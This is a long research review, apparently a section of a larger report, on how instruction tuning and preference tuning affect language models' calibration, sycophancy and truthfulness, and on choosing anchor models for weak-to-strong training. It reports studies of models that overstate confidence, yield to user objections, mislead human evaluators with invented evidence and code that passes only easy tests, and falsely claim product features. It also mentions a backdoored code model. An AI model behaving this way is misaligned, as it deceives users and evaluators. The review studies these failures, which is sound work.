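In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed the options with letters. Calibration usually improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. It also depended on the format of the question, and got much worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

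In a quick additional test, Kadavath and colleagues found that a model they had tuned with RLHF to be helpful and harmless appeared badly miscalibrated on three sets of questions. They then applied temperature scaling, which divides a model's logits (the scores it converts into probabilities) by a constant *T*. Values of *T* above 1 spread probability more evenly, and the same value, *T* = 2.5, largely fixed the calibration on all three sets. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort confidence in ways that temperature scaling could not repair.

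OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 included a plot of the model's calibration before and after RLHF, which showed the same deterioration. Few developers have published such comparisons since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine later model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3 and Olmo 3, and found no calibration results in any.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion about which stage harms calibration in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on instruction data and measured its calibration on next-word prediction, facts from Wikipedia, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, and more passes through the data worsened it further. Alpaca, a set of responses generated by a GPT model, harmed calibration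 more than the same amount of human-written data from OpenAssistant. Applying RLHF to the Alpaca-tuned model did not make calibration significantly worse.

That last result is only weak evidence that RLHF doesn't harm calibration. Zhu and colleagues ran RLHF with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, and they had already found that LoRA protects calibration during instruction tuning. The model was also poorly calibrated before RLHF began.

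The damage from instruction tuning is harder to dismiss, although it doesn't contradict the Mistral results. Alpaca's responses are similar to one another, and a model trained for three passes over such a small, uniform dataset can fit its style closely without staying calibrated elsewhere. An SFT checkpoint's calibration may depend on how varied its instruction data was and how long it trained, so a developer should measure it before using the checkpoint as an anchor.

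### Reward models favour confident wording

Preference tuning can also train a model to state high confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after preference tuning by asking each to rate its confidence in its answers from 0 to 10. SFT checkpoints gave a wide range of ratings, while models tuned with RLHF or DPO gave mostly high ones.

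To find the cause, Leng and colleagues added random confidence ratings to pairs of responses from a benchmark for reward models. In one test, the two responses were identical except that one ended with a rating between 7 and 10 and the other with one between 0 and 3. The reward models consistently scored the more confident version higher, even when the benchmark marked the response as worse. When the researchers put the high rating on the worse response and the low rating on the better one, the reward models gave the worse response the higher score much more often.

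A model trained on such a reward can get a higher reward by sounding certain, whatever the quality of its answer. In the main experiments, standard RLHF generally raised accuracy but increased ECE and lowered AUC.

Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. The first retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. On school mathematics problems, this cut the ECE of Llama3-8B by 6.44 percentage points compared with standard RLHF and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. The other remedy leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training:

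adjusted reward = *r* + 2 × (*r* − recent average) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

*r* is the score for the response with its confidence rating removed. If a response scores 1 above the recent average, a stated confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to the reward and one of 0.1 subtracts 0.8. If the response scores 1 below average, the signs reverse. Either remedy could produce a chat anchor with better-calibrated confidence, but both still rely on the reward model to distinguish good responses from bad ones.

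### Base and chat pairs in 2025 and 2026

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) provides the clearest recent comparison. The researchers used MMLU to test six pairs of base and chat models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3 from 2025. They ran each chat model twice, once with the plain prompt used for the base model and once in its usual chat format, which separates the effect of training from that of the format.

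| Model | Base accuracy | Chat accuracy, plain prompt | Base ECE | Chat ECE, plain prompt | Chat ECE, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 68.8% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 78.6% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 69.8% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 82.1% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 57.0% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
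| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.4% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training raised ECE by an average of 0.13 with the plain prompt, and the chat format added about 0.03. The Brier score also got worse for every model, despite the gains in accuracy. In the most extreme case, Gemma 3 4B with the chat format, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured 58% accuracy and an ECE of almost exactly 0.42, which is what a model certain of every answer would have at that accuracy. The comparison uses only the finished chat models, so it doesn't separate the effects of instruction tuning and preference tuning.

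They also asked the models directly about their confidence. When they measured the probability a model gave to "true" after a question and a proposed answer, every base model had a lower ECE than its chat version. For Gemma 3 4B, the ECE was 0.02 for the base model and 0.65 for the chat version. When they asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage, the base models still did better than the chat models, but the base models' ECE ranged from 0.17 to 0.52. A developer who uses a base model as an anchor should therefore use its probabilities and ignore the percentages it writes.

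Chat models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the assistant's or the user's part of the conversation and asked how likely it was to be correct. Putting it in the assistant's part raised average confidence by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how they asked, and worsened calibration. They found the same pattern in GPT-5.2, with increases of about 8 to 22 points.

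They call this ownership bias, though the test covered all four options for each question, so most of the "own" answers were ones the model would not have chosen. The result still matters when an anchor checks a student's answers, because presenting them as a user's should make the anchor's confidence more reliable. The two presentations may also need different temperatures.

*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) also found that calibration was significantly worse after instruction tuning on many measures of confidence. Most models gave well-calibrated probabilities to multiple-choice options, but the paper describes those of the instruction-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models as "actively anti-calibrated".

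### Where base models did worse

Instruction tuning sometimes improves calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on sorting 500 requests by what the user wanted. Three of the instruction-tuned models were better calibrated than their base versions, and five were worse. For Qwen2.5-3B, instruction tuning reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.220 to 0.085.

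The base models in the intent-classification tests had no worked examples in their prompts, so uncertainty about the expected format may explain part of the results. Nakkiran and colleagues, by contrast, gave every model five examples. The intent-classification results suggest that a prompt without examples is a poor way to measure an anchor's confidence.

*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) proposes using a base model to correct its chat version without changing the chat model's weights. But *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that base models' confidence was a worse target than self-consistency for calibrating five Qwen3 reasoning models on mathematics, science and trivia questions. Self-consistency samples several answers from the reasoning model itself and measures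 how often they agree.

A serious objection to base anchors is that, on problems that need several steps, the probability a base model quickly assigns to an answer may be a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. A reasoning model sampled repeatedly works through the problem each time, although it can make the same mistake each time.

### What one temperature can repair

For a yes-or-no question, temperature scaling divides the log-odds by *T*. Any positive *T* leaves their sign unchanged, so a probability above 50% stays above it and a probability below 50% stays below. Two invented cases show why this matters:

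| | Base model | Chat model | Chat model at *T* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer, more confidence | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Changed answer | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

In the first row, the temperature recovers the base model's probability. In the second, it makes the chat model less certain, but the judgment stays on the opposite side of 50% from the base model's. Even a very high temperature would only bring it close to 50%. With more than two options, the top option also stays the same at any temperature. Successful temperature scaling, including in the RLHF result from Kadavath and colleagues, therefore shows that a model was overconfident, but not whether training changed its answers.

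A single temperature doesn't always restore calibration. Xiao and colleagues tested four preference-tuned models with ECEs between 0.14 and 0.20 on a mix of multiple-choice questions. Using one temperature per model lowered these to between 0.06 and 0.11. On a separate set of science questions, temperature scaling cut the ECE of Vicuna-7B from 0.085 to 0.022, but that of Olmo 2 7B only from 0.133 to 0.116. Overconfidence evidently varied with the kind of question. Xiao and colleagues chose models with notably poor calibration, and they note that the official Llama-3.1-8B was decently calibrated in their tests.

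Their own remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning, further trains the preference-tuned model on questions from the relevant subjects and their correct answers. It reduced ECE to between 0.02 and 0.07 on the mixed questions and raised accuracy slightly. Unlike temperature scaling, it can change the model's answers. Both methods need questions with known answers, and calibration-aware fine-tuning used 3,000. A developer who lacks answers to the target questions would have to calibrate the anchor on easier ones and hope that the correction carries over.

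Leng and colleagues provide the best evidence that preference tuning can destroy information about confidence. The AUC of the models' stated confidence fell after RLHF, meaning it separated correct answers from incorrect ones less well. If a chat model's confidence ratings are 9 out of 10 for nearly every answer, rescaling them can't recover which answers were doubtful. These results measure only stated confidence, and the models' underlying probabilities may have kept more of the information.

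In the MMLU results from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, post-training raised accuracy by between 0.7 and 7.5 percentage points with the same plain prompt, so at least that share of the top answers must have changed. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found another difference that temperature scaling can't remove. It compared Llama 2 with its RLHF-tuned chat version on reworded questions, and wording accounted for more of the variation in the chat model's answers than in the base model's. An anchor like this could push a student toward different answers to the same question, depending on how the developer phrases it.

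Overall, the chat models scored higher than the base models on MMLU. But a gain of 7.5 points could combine 10 points of corrections with 2.5 points of new errors, and anchoring a student to the chat model would pull it toward both.

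## Sycophancy measured at each training stage

If an instruction-tuned anchor tends to agree with people, the student may learn to do the same. A base anchor avoids this problem only if base models are not sycophantic themselves, and researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether they are.

### The dispute over base models

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) tested Anthropic's models on short biographies in which a user states an opinion, each followed by a question about that opinion with two possible answers. In one, a language researcher rejects the claim that most work on open-ended text generation is on the wrong track, then asks whether the model agrees with the claim. Larger models sided with the user more often, while the number of RLHF steps made little difference. Large models showed strong agreement with the user even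 at zero steps, before any preference tuning.

Sycophancy is odd in a model that has only learned to predict text. The prompt labelled the speakers "Human" and "Assistant" and gave no other clue to the assistant's character, so a well-calibrated model should have given some probability to an assistant that disagrees. Perez and colleagues suggested that the behavior may come from web forums such as Reddit, where people often talk to others who share their views.

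In 2023 nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer, tested OpenAI's models on the questions about language research and got a different result. The base models davinci and davinci-002 sided with the user about 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected of a model that ignores the user's view, and agreement did not increase with model size. The instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 sided with the user more than 90% of the time. But text-davinci-001, which had the same type of fine-tuning as text-davinci-002, did so only about 60% of the time, so the type of fine-tuning alone could not explain the difference.

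Readers suggested several reasons why the two sets of base models might differ:

- **Prompt format.** Anthropic's prompts ended with "I believe the best answer is". Adding those words raised davinci's agreement from 53.7% to 56.7% and lowered davinci-002's from 53.5% to 52.6%, far too little to explain the gap.
- **Scoring.** nostalgebraist had averaged the probability of the agreeing answer, while Perez and colleagues counted how often it was the likelier of the two. Counting it their way gave similar results.
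- **Context distillation.** This method trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one. Anthropic had used it elsewhere with a prompt full of polite, helpful assistants, and a model trained that way would not be a true base model. Perez replied that the paper had not used it.
- **Training data.** The companies may have pretrained on text with different habits of agreement. Outsiders could not check this.

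Perez also accepted that other prompts might give different results, since the paper had tried only one. Later studies did not settle the matter. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, cite studies that trace sycophancy to pretraining, to instruction tuning and to preference tuning. One study they cite found that Google's larger PaLM base models were sycophantic and that instruction tuning made them more so.

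### Do human judges reward agreement?

The common explanation for sycophancy is that people reward it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested this on the helpfulness comparisons Anthropic had collected for RLHF. They described each pair of responses by 23 features and fitted a statistical model to predict which response people chose. With the other features held equal, people were somewhat more likely to choose a response if it matched the user's beliefs, but also if it was truthful. Both people and preference models trained on their choices sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic response to a correct one.

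*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows this finding. It examines three preference datasets, including Anthropic's, and accounts for whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred responses were slightly more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Agreeing with a correct user is not an error, but a reward model trained on these preferences could still learn the cruder rule that agreement is good.

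A bias in the preference data does not show how much sycophancy preference tuning adds to a model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) calls the evidence on this mostly observational, because studies rarely separate the effects of the learned reward and the training algorithm. Comparing checkpoints from each stage of one pipeline at least shows when sycophancy appears.

### Three open pipelines, stage by stage

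Yang and colleagues tested every released checkpoint of three small open models on three benchmarks. The models were SmolLM3 3B from Hugging Face, Olmo 3 7B, and Tülu 3 8B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base model.

The opinion benchmark reuses the biographies from Perez and colleagues, with questions on language research, philosophy and politics. The score is the share of replies that match the user's view, so 50% is neutral.

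The social benchmark, ELEPHANT, uses requests for advice, statements that contain a doubtful assumption, and Reddit posts whose authors were in the wrong, according to other readers. Its summary score averages four rates: two measure how often replies validate the user's feelings, one how often they avoid direct guidance, and one how often they accept the user's framing of the situation.

The pushback benchmark, SycEval, tests a model on questions from school mathematics and medicine, then challenges it with arguments for a wrong answer. The score is the share of these challenges that turn an initially correct answer into an incorrect one.

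| Benchmark | Model | Base | SFT | Preference-tuned | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion agreement | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |
| Yielding under pushback | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
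| | Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

Base models were the least sycophantic on opinions and personal advice, but the most likely to give up a correct answer under pushback. Most of the change came before preference tuning. Each SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as its preference-tuned successor. Preference tuning raised the score in only 4 of the 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

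The 92% figure, which comes from Tülu 3's opinion score, understates the effect of preference tuning there. Because a model that ignores the user still scores 50%, Tülu 3's base model had already reached 78% of the preference-tuned score. Opinion agreement rose by 19.9 points from the base model to the preference-tuned model, and preference tuning accounted for 7.2 of those points, more than a third.

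Olmo 3's largest rise in opinion agreement, 11.7 points, came during reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, so a developer cannot assume that rewarding correct answers leaves sycophancy unchanged. Because this stage followed preference tuning, the result is weak evidence about RL-Zero, the Olmo 3 line that skips preference tuning.

The social scores combine behaviours that changed by different amounts. Counting only coherent replies, the base models validated the user's feelings on open-ended advice questions 37% to 47% of the time, and the final models did so 60% to 88% of the time. People answering the same questions did so 19% of the time. The base models already accepted doubtful assumptions 77% to 86% of the time, and the final models did so only slightly more often. If a student only has to judge claims true or false, an anchor's tendency to accept false premises should matter more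 than its sympathetic tone, and using a base model does little to avoid that tendency.

### Pushback in mathematics and medicine

The fall in yielding under pushback comes mainly from mathematics. Splitting the scores by subject gives a less favourable picture of post-training:

| Model | Subject | Base | SFT | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | Mathematics | 65.6% | 37.0% | 25.2% |
| | Medicine | 66.1% | 86.0% | 80.2% |
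| Olmo 3 | Mathematics | 76.8% | 46.9% | 60.6% |
| | Medicine | 84.1% | 86.7% | 81.6% |
| Tülu 3 | Mathematics | 54.6% | 27.6% | 24.6% |
| | Medicine | 61.2% | 79.6% | 71.9% |

On medical questions, all three SFT checkpoints and two of the three final models gave in to user objections more often than their base models did. A model can redo a calculation when a user objects, but it has no comparable way to check a medical fact. Weak-to-strong fine-tuning targets questions that are also hard to check, so the medical results may be the better guide.

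The combined score also depends on how many questions of each kind a model first answers correctly. Tülu 3's scores imply that mathematics questions made up about a third of the challenges for its base model and about 55% for the final model. The base model yielded 59.0% of the time and the final model 45.7%, but with the base model's mix of subjects, the final model would have yielded about 56% of the time. Most of the apparent improvement therefore comes from the change in the mix.

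### How reliable are the base-model scores?

Base models are harder to test because they often don't produce a usable reply. On the social benchmark, Yang and colleagues kept only replies that GPT-4o-mini judged coherent and responsive. Between 15% and 48% of the base models' replies passed this filter, depending on the model and the type of question, compared with over 90% for most later checkpoints.

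This filter raised the base models' scores. Without it, Olmo 3's base model would average about 37% instead of 52.9%, and the other two about 30% and 38%. Removing incoherent replies is reasonable because they rarely contain validation, but the remaining replies may be those in which the base model was already writing like an assistant. Social sycophancy rises after SFT with or without the filter.

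A stricter format did not solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues asked for a one-word verdict on whether a Reddit poster was in the wrong, SmolLM3's base model almost always blamed the poster and Olmo 3's almost never did. They attribute this to each model favoring one label regardless of the post.

The pushback prompts also differed between base and chat checkpoints. Chat checkpoints received the objection as an ordinary message in a conversation, while base models received a plain transcript in which the objection was followed by "Revised Answer:". That label makes a changed answer a more likely continuation, so it may have inflated the base models' scores.

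In half of the challenges, a note before the question stated a wrong answer. The other half were replies to the model's answer. Some challenges of both kinds claimed expertise or cited an invented paper. A model could therefore score high because it accepts claims in the prompt, even if it has no particular tendency to please the user.

Yang and colleagues also used GPT models to judge the replies. They acknowledge that these judges may have made errors, particularly on malformed base-model text, and that results from three small model families may not hold for larger models.

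### Tracing sycophancy to the training data

To look for the source of the behaviour, Yang and colleagues took 450 of the opinion questions and compared each model's activations with the answer that agreed with the user against those with the other answer. The average difference gave a "sycophancy direction". Adding a multiple of this direction to the activations raised judged sycophancy on 20 new prompts from 23 to 50 out of 100 for SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 for Tülu 3. For Olmo 3, the score rose only from 27 to 28, though the same method at another layer raised it to about 35.

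Yang and colleagues then measured how strongly samples of the training data activated this direction. SFT and preference data scored about the same in SmolLM3, SFT data scored higher in Tülu 3, and preference data scored higher in Olmo 3. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference pairs, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family were SFT datasets. They conclude that most exposure to sycophantic data probably happens during SFT.

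This evidence suggests, but does not prove, that the SFT data caused the sycophancy, because the experiments did not include retraining a model without the high-scoring datasets. The highest-scoring dataset for Olmo 3 consists of mathematics problems about named people, such as a Mr. Johnson who weighs his cows, so the direction may partly track a friendly, personal style. Strong steering also pushed models toward the word "Agree" even when agreeing with the user meant answering "Disagree".

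Average activation is also a poor measure of what preference data teaches. DPO trains on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, and the chosen ones activated the direction more strongly in all three families. Preference data could therefore increase sycophancy even if its average activation were no higher than SFT data's.

An SFT checkpoint may also show the effects of preference tuning done on other models. Yang and colleagues note that preference-tuned frontier models generated a sizable share of the SFT data. Skipping preference tuning in one's own pipeline does not remove the tendencies of the models that generated the examples.

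### When preference tuning does increase yielding

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect of preference tuning in Olmo 3 7B. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly and challenged each answer with 11 objections, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The SFT checkpoint switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time and the DPO checkpoint 32%. Yang and colleagues measured a rise of 3.3 points at the same stage.

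The objections probably explain much of the difference. Yang and colleagues' objections always named a wrong answer and often gave invented support for it. They persuaded the SFT checkpoint 60.5% of the time, which left less room for an increase. Blank and colleagues' objections could express little more than displeasure. Using the same questions for every model also kept changes in accuracy from altering the mix of questions.

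The increase did not come from examples of models giving in to users, since only 11 examples in Olmo 3's preference data involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed sycophantic agreement. Half of the data paired a chosen response from Qwen3-32B with a rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, and the larger model gave in to users 22.5 times as often. When Blank and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in this half and trained on it alone, the resulting model gave in only 0.6% of the time.

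Across 15 student models trained on different pairs of teachers, the log of the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy. Tülu 3's official preference tuning slightly reduced yielding, but retraining the SFT checkpoint on responses from the two Qwen models more than doubled it. Preference tuning can therefore raise or lower sycophancy, depending on which models wrote the responses.

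In Olmo 3, using an SFT checkpoint as the anchor avoids some of the yielding to bare objections, but little of the opinion agreement or social sycophancy. In Tülu 3, it offers no clear advantage. A model can also acquire these behaviors at stages other than preference tuning. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work on OLMo 2 that found the model's internal responses to a user's cues were largely in place after SFT.

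### Deference to the prompt in base models

Yao, Parihar and colleagues help explain why base models can look both sycophantic and stubborn. They tested 13 checkpoints from five model lines on four sets of multiple-choice questions, asking each question with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B". They read the probability of each answer directly, so they didn't need a judge.

They separate how firmly a model held its answer from how far the claim moved it. Firmness is the model's initial log-odds lead for its own answer over the suggested one, and the "push" is how much the claim reduces that lead. Suppose a base model starts with a lead of 1 on a two-option question, a chat model starts with a lead of 3, and the same claim pushes each by 1.5. The base model's probability for its original answer falls from 0.73 to 0.38, so it changes its answer. The chat model's falls from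 0.95 to 0.82, so it keeps its answer. Counting changed answers would make the chat model look more resistant, although the push was the same for both.

Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt, and it deferred more to some sources than others, in the same order as its post-trained versions. A professor's claim, for instance, moved it more than an unreliable person's. This makes sense for a text predictor, since documents often go on to confirm what an expert says in them.

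When the user replied to an answer with only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," base models largely kept their answers. Among answers held equally firmly, every post-trained checkpoint abandoned its answer more often than its base model did. When the objection named another answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as often as weakly held ones. That looks more like compliance than a response to evidence, because evidence should affect a doubtful answer more than a certain one.

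A base anchor should therefore be less vulnerable to a user's displeasure, although Yao, Parihar and colleagues cite a study in which base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters gave up their answers about half the time after a challenge that gave no reasons. A base anchor can also still follow a mistaken claim in the text.

### What reaches the student through a KL penalty

A KL penalty compares the student with the anchor only on the training prompts. If those prompts contain no user opinions, the anchor cannot agree with one, however sycophantic it would be in conversation.

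Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, provide a simple model of this. They treat a sycophantic model's answer as a mixture of its honest answer and the user's view. If *h* is the anchor's honest probability of "yes", *v* is 1 when the user says yes and 0 when the user says no, and *s* is the share of answers that simply follow the user, the anchor's probability is

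*r* = (1 − *s*)*h* + *sv*

With forward KL on both terms, the student's probability is then

*p* = (1 − λ)*q* + λ(1 − *s*)*h* + λ*sv*

The user's view has a weight of λ*s* in the student's prediction. For example, suppose *s* = 0.25, λ = 0.5, and a true claim has a weak label of 0.3. If the user states no opinion, the anchor gives the claim a probability of 0.8 and the student gives it 0.55. If the user says the claim is false, the anchor's probability drops to 0.6 and the student's to 0.45, so the student wrongly judges the claim to be probably false.

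The push measured by Yao, Parihar and colleagues gives a similar result for reverse KL. A push of 1.5 in the anchor's log-odds moves the student by λ × 1.5, or 0.75 at λ = 0.5. The student moves this much even if the anchor was so confident that its top answer never changed, so a low rate of changed answers does not make an anchor safe.

Developers can measure the size of the effect by asking an anchor the same questions with and without a user's opinion in the prompt. When Mytsyk and colleagues did this with the finished SmolLM3 model on true-or-false questions, 23% of its answers changed. Developers should run this test on the kind of prompt they plan to train on, because users' opinions are common in conversations collected for reward modelling but absent from bare science questions.

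When a prompt does contain opinions, a developer could remove them from the anchor's copy while the student gets the original. The KL penalty would then pull the student toward the anchor's answer to the prompt without opinions. This would also protect against a base anchor deferring to the user's claim.

Opinion-free prompts do not fully prevent sycophancy. They give the student no practice in resisting opinions, so a student that starts from a chat model may keep the sycophancy already in its weights. Blank and colleagues also found that sycophancy can spread through neutral-looking responses. Ordinary supervised training on the chosen responses increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, so the contrast between good and bad responses seems to account for much of the spread. They did not test a KL penalty.

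Weight interpolation offers no such control, because it mixes in the anchor's parameters regardless of what the training prompts contained. Its effect on sycophancy can also be hard to predict. SmolLM3's final model is a weighted average of its preference-tuned checkpoint and a checkpoint trained for long documents. The final model's opinion agreement was 91.7%, almost the same as the preference-tuned checkpoint's 91.8% and well above the long-document checkpoint's 80.9%. Under pushback, it yielded 42.6% of the time, less often than either checkpoint.

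## Whether approval training changes what a model believes or only what it says

A chat model that agrees with a mistaken user may have lost track of the truth, or it may still represent the truth internally but answer differently. Most sycophancy tests cannot distinguish these cases because they record only answers. In the earlier worked example, preference tuning lowered the probability of a true claim from 0.7 to 0.3. If the tuning changed what the model believes, its activations would no longer support a better estimate than 0.3. If it changed only what the model says, another way of reading the same activations could still recover an estimate near 0.7.

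Whether approval training changes a chat model's beliefs or only its statements determines how much harm the model does as an anchor. A KL penalty compares output probabilities, so it pulls the student toward the chat model's probabilities in either case. Starting weights and weight interpolation pass on internal features, and fine-tuning can learn a new way to turn those features into answers. So if approval training changes only statements, a chat model could supply starting weights but would make a poor KL target. If it changes beliefs, the chat model is a poor choice for both roles on the affected questions.

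Researchers can't observe a model's beliefs directly, so they estimate them by rewording the question or looking for patterns in the model's activations. The answer to a reworded question is still an output, which preference tuning could also have changed. Activations are stronger evidence, but a pattern that separates true statements from false ones might track something else, such as how widely people accept them.

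### Approval can rise without correctness

RLHF can make a model's wrong answers more convincing without making it more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed this on two tasks. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test in the benchmark. Each comparison was between a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on example answers (SFT) and the same model after RLHF.

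The reading task had two versions of the reward, one from a model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other from a model trained on general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests, which imitated the few simple tests human evaluators tended to write. Evaluators then judged the outputs, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more when they were right.

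| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often, so the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, probably caused the problem.

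Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. One program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the program written before RLHF.

None of this shows what the models believed. A model that argues well for a wrong answer may believe that answer. The flat accuracy suggests that RLHF did not, on balance, make the models choose wrong answers more often, but accuracy would also stay flat if RLHF corrected some answers and introduced as many new errors.

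The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's activations. They adapted a detector that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. On the RLHF-tuned model, it did little better than chance. The model's activations may not have encoded which programs were wrong, or the detector may have relied on the wrong pattern.

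The clearest danger for an anchored student is in the arguments it writes. A KL penalty on whole responses would pull the student toward the kind of argument that misleads evaluators. If the same evaluators also supply the weak labels, those labels will get worse too. The danger is smaller for a student that outputs only a probability.

The Chatbot Arena result is the most relevant to ordinary preference tuning, because its reward came from general preferences and nobody designed that reward to mislead. But the models were small, and they trained on the same kind of task the evaluators judged.

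### When claims stop following yes-or-no answers

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, compared a model's claims with a separate estimate of its beliefs. The model played a shop assistant that could see a table of product features, while the customer could see only prices. The customer asked for a particular feature, such as an OLED screen. The researchers varied whether the table listed this feature for the cheapest product, ruled it out or left it unspecified. They compared two Llama models before and after RLHF for customer satisfaction, and counted how often each claimed that the product had the feature:

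| What the table showed | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3 8B, after | Llama 2 7B, before | Llama 2 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Feature unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

To estimate belief, they asked the model directly whether the product had the feature, with "yes" and "no" as numbered options, and read the probability of its first token. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index", named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that disregards the truth:

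index = 1 − |*r*|

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's belief and its claim, where the claim is coded as 1 if the model affirms the feature and 0 if it denies it. The index is 0 when claims follow beliefs perfectly (or always contradict them) and 1 when the two are unrelated.

Suppose a model gives half of the products a 0.9 probability of having the feature and the other half 0.1. If it claims the feature only for the first half, the index is 0. If it also claims the feature for 80% of the second half, *r* falls to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67, although its beliefs have not changed.

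RLHF raised the measured index by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had become uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it, which would mean that RLHF changed what they said rather than what they believed.

The evidence for unchanged beliefs is limited. The "belief" was itself a model output. The facts were in the prompt, so the model only had to reread the table to answer correctly. Preference tuning might do more lasting damage to knowledge that a model has to recall from its weights. A higher index shows that claims are less closely related to beliefs, but not that the beliefs are still accurate.

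Liang and colleagues treat the probability a model gives to "yes" as its belief. On a classification task, the student also outputs a probability of "yes", so a KL penalty could compare the two. A chat model that misleads customers in conversation might therefore still be a usable KL target for short, direct questions, though it would be a bad target for the conversations.

The shop is also a harsher test than most preference tuning, because RLHF rewarded immediate satisfaction in situations where an honest answer often disappoints and the customer cannot check it. Liang and colleagues counted four kinds of misleading language, including vague qualifiers and true statements that leave out something important. These rose by 27% to 58% in the shop but only by about 8% to 10% across 2,400 other scenarios. Liang and colleagues describe the starting models as base models, but the models' sample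 replies before RLHF read like those of a trained assistant. The results may therefore show what further preference tuning does to a chat model rather than a base model.

### A truth direction shared by base and chat models

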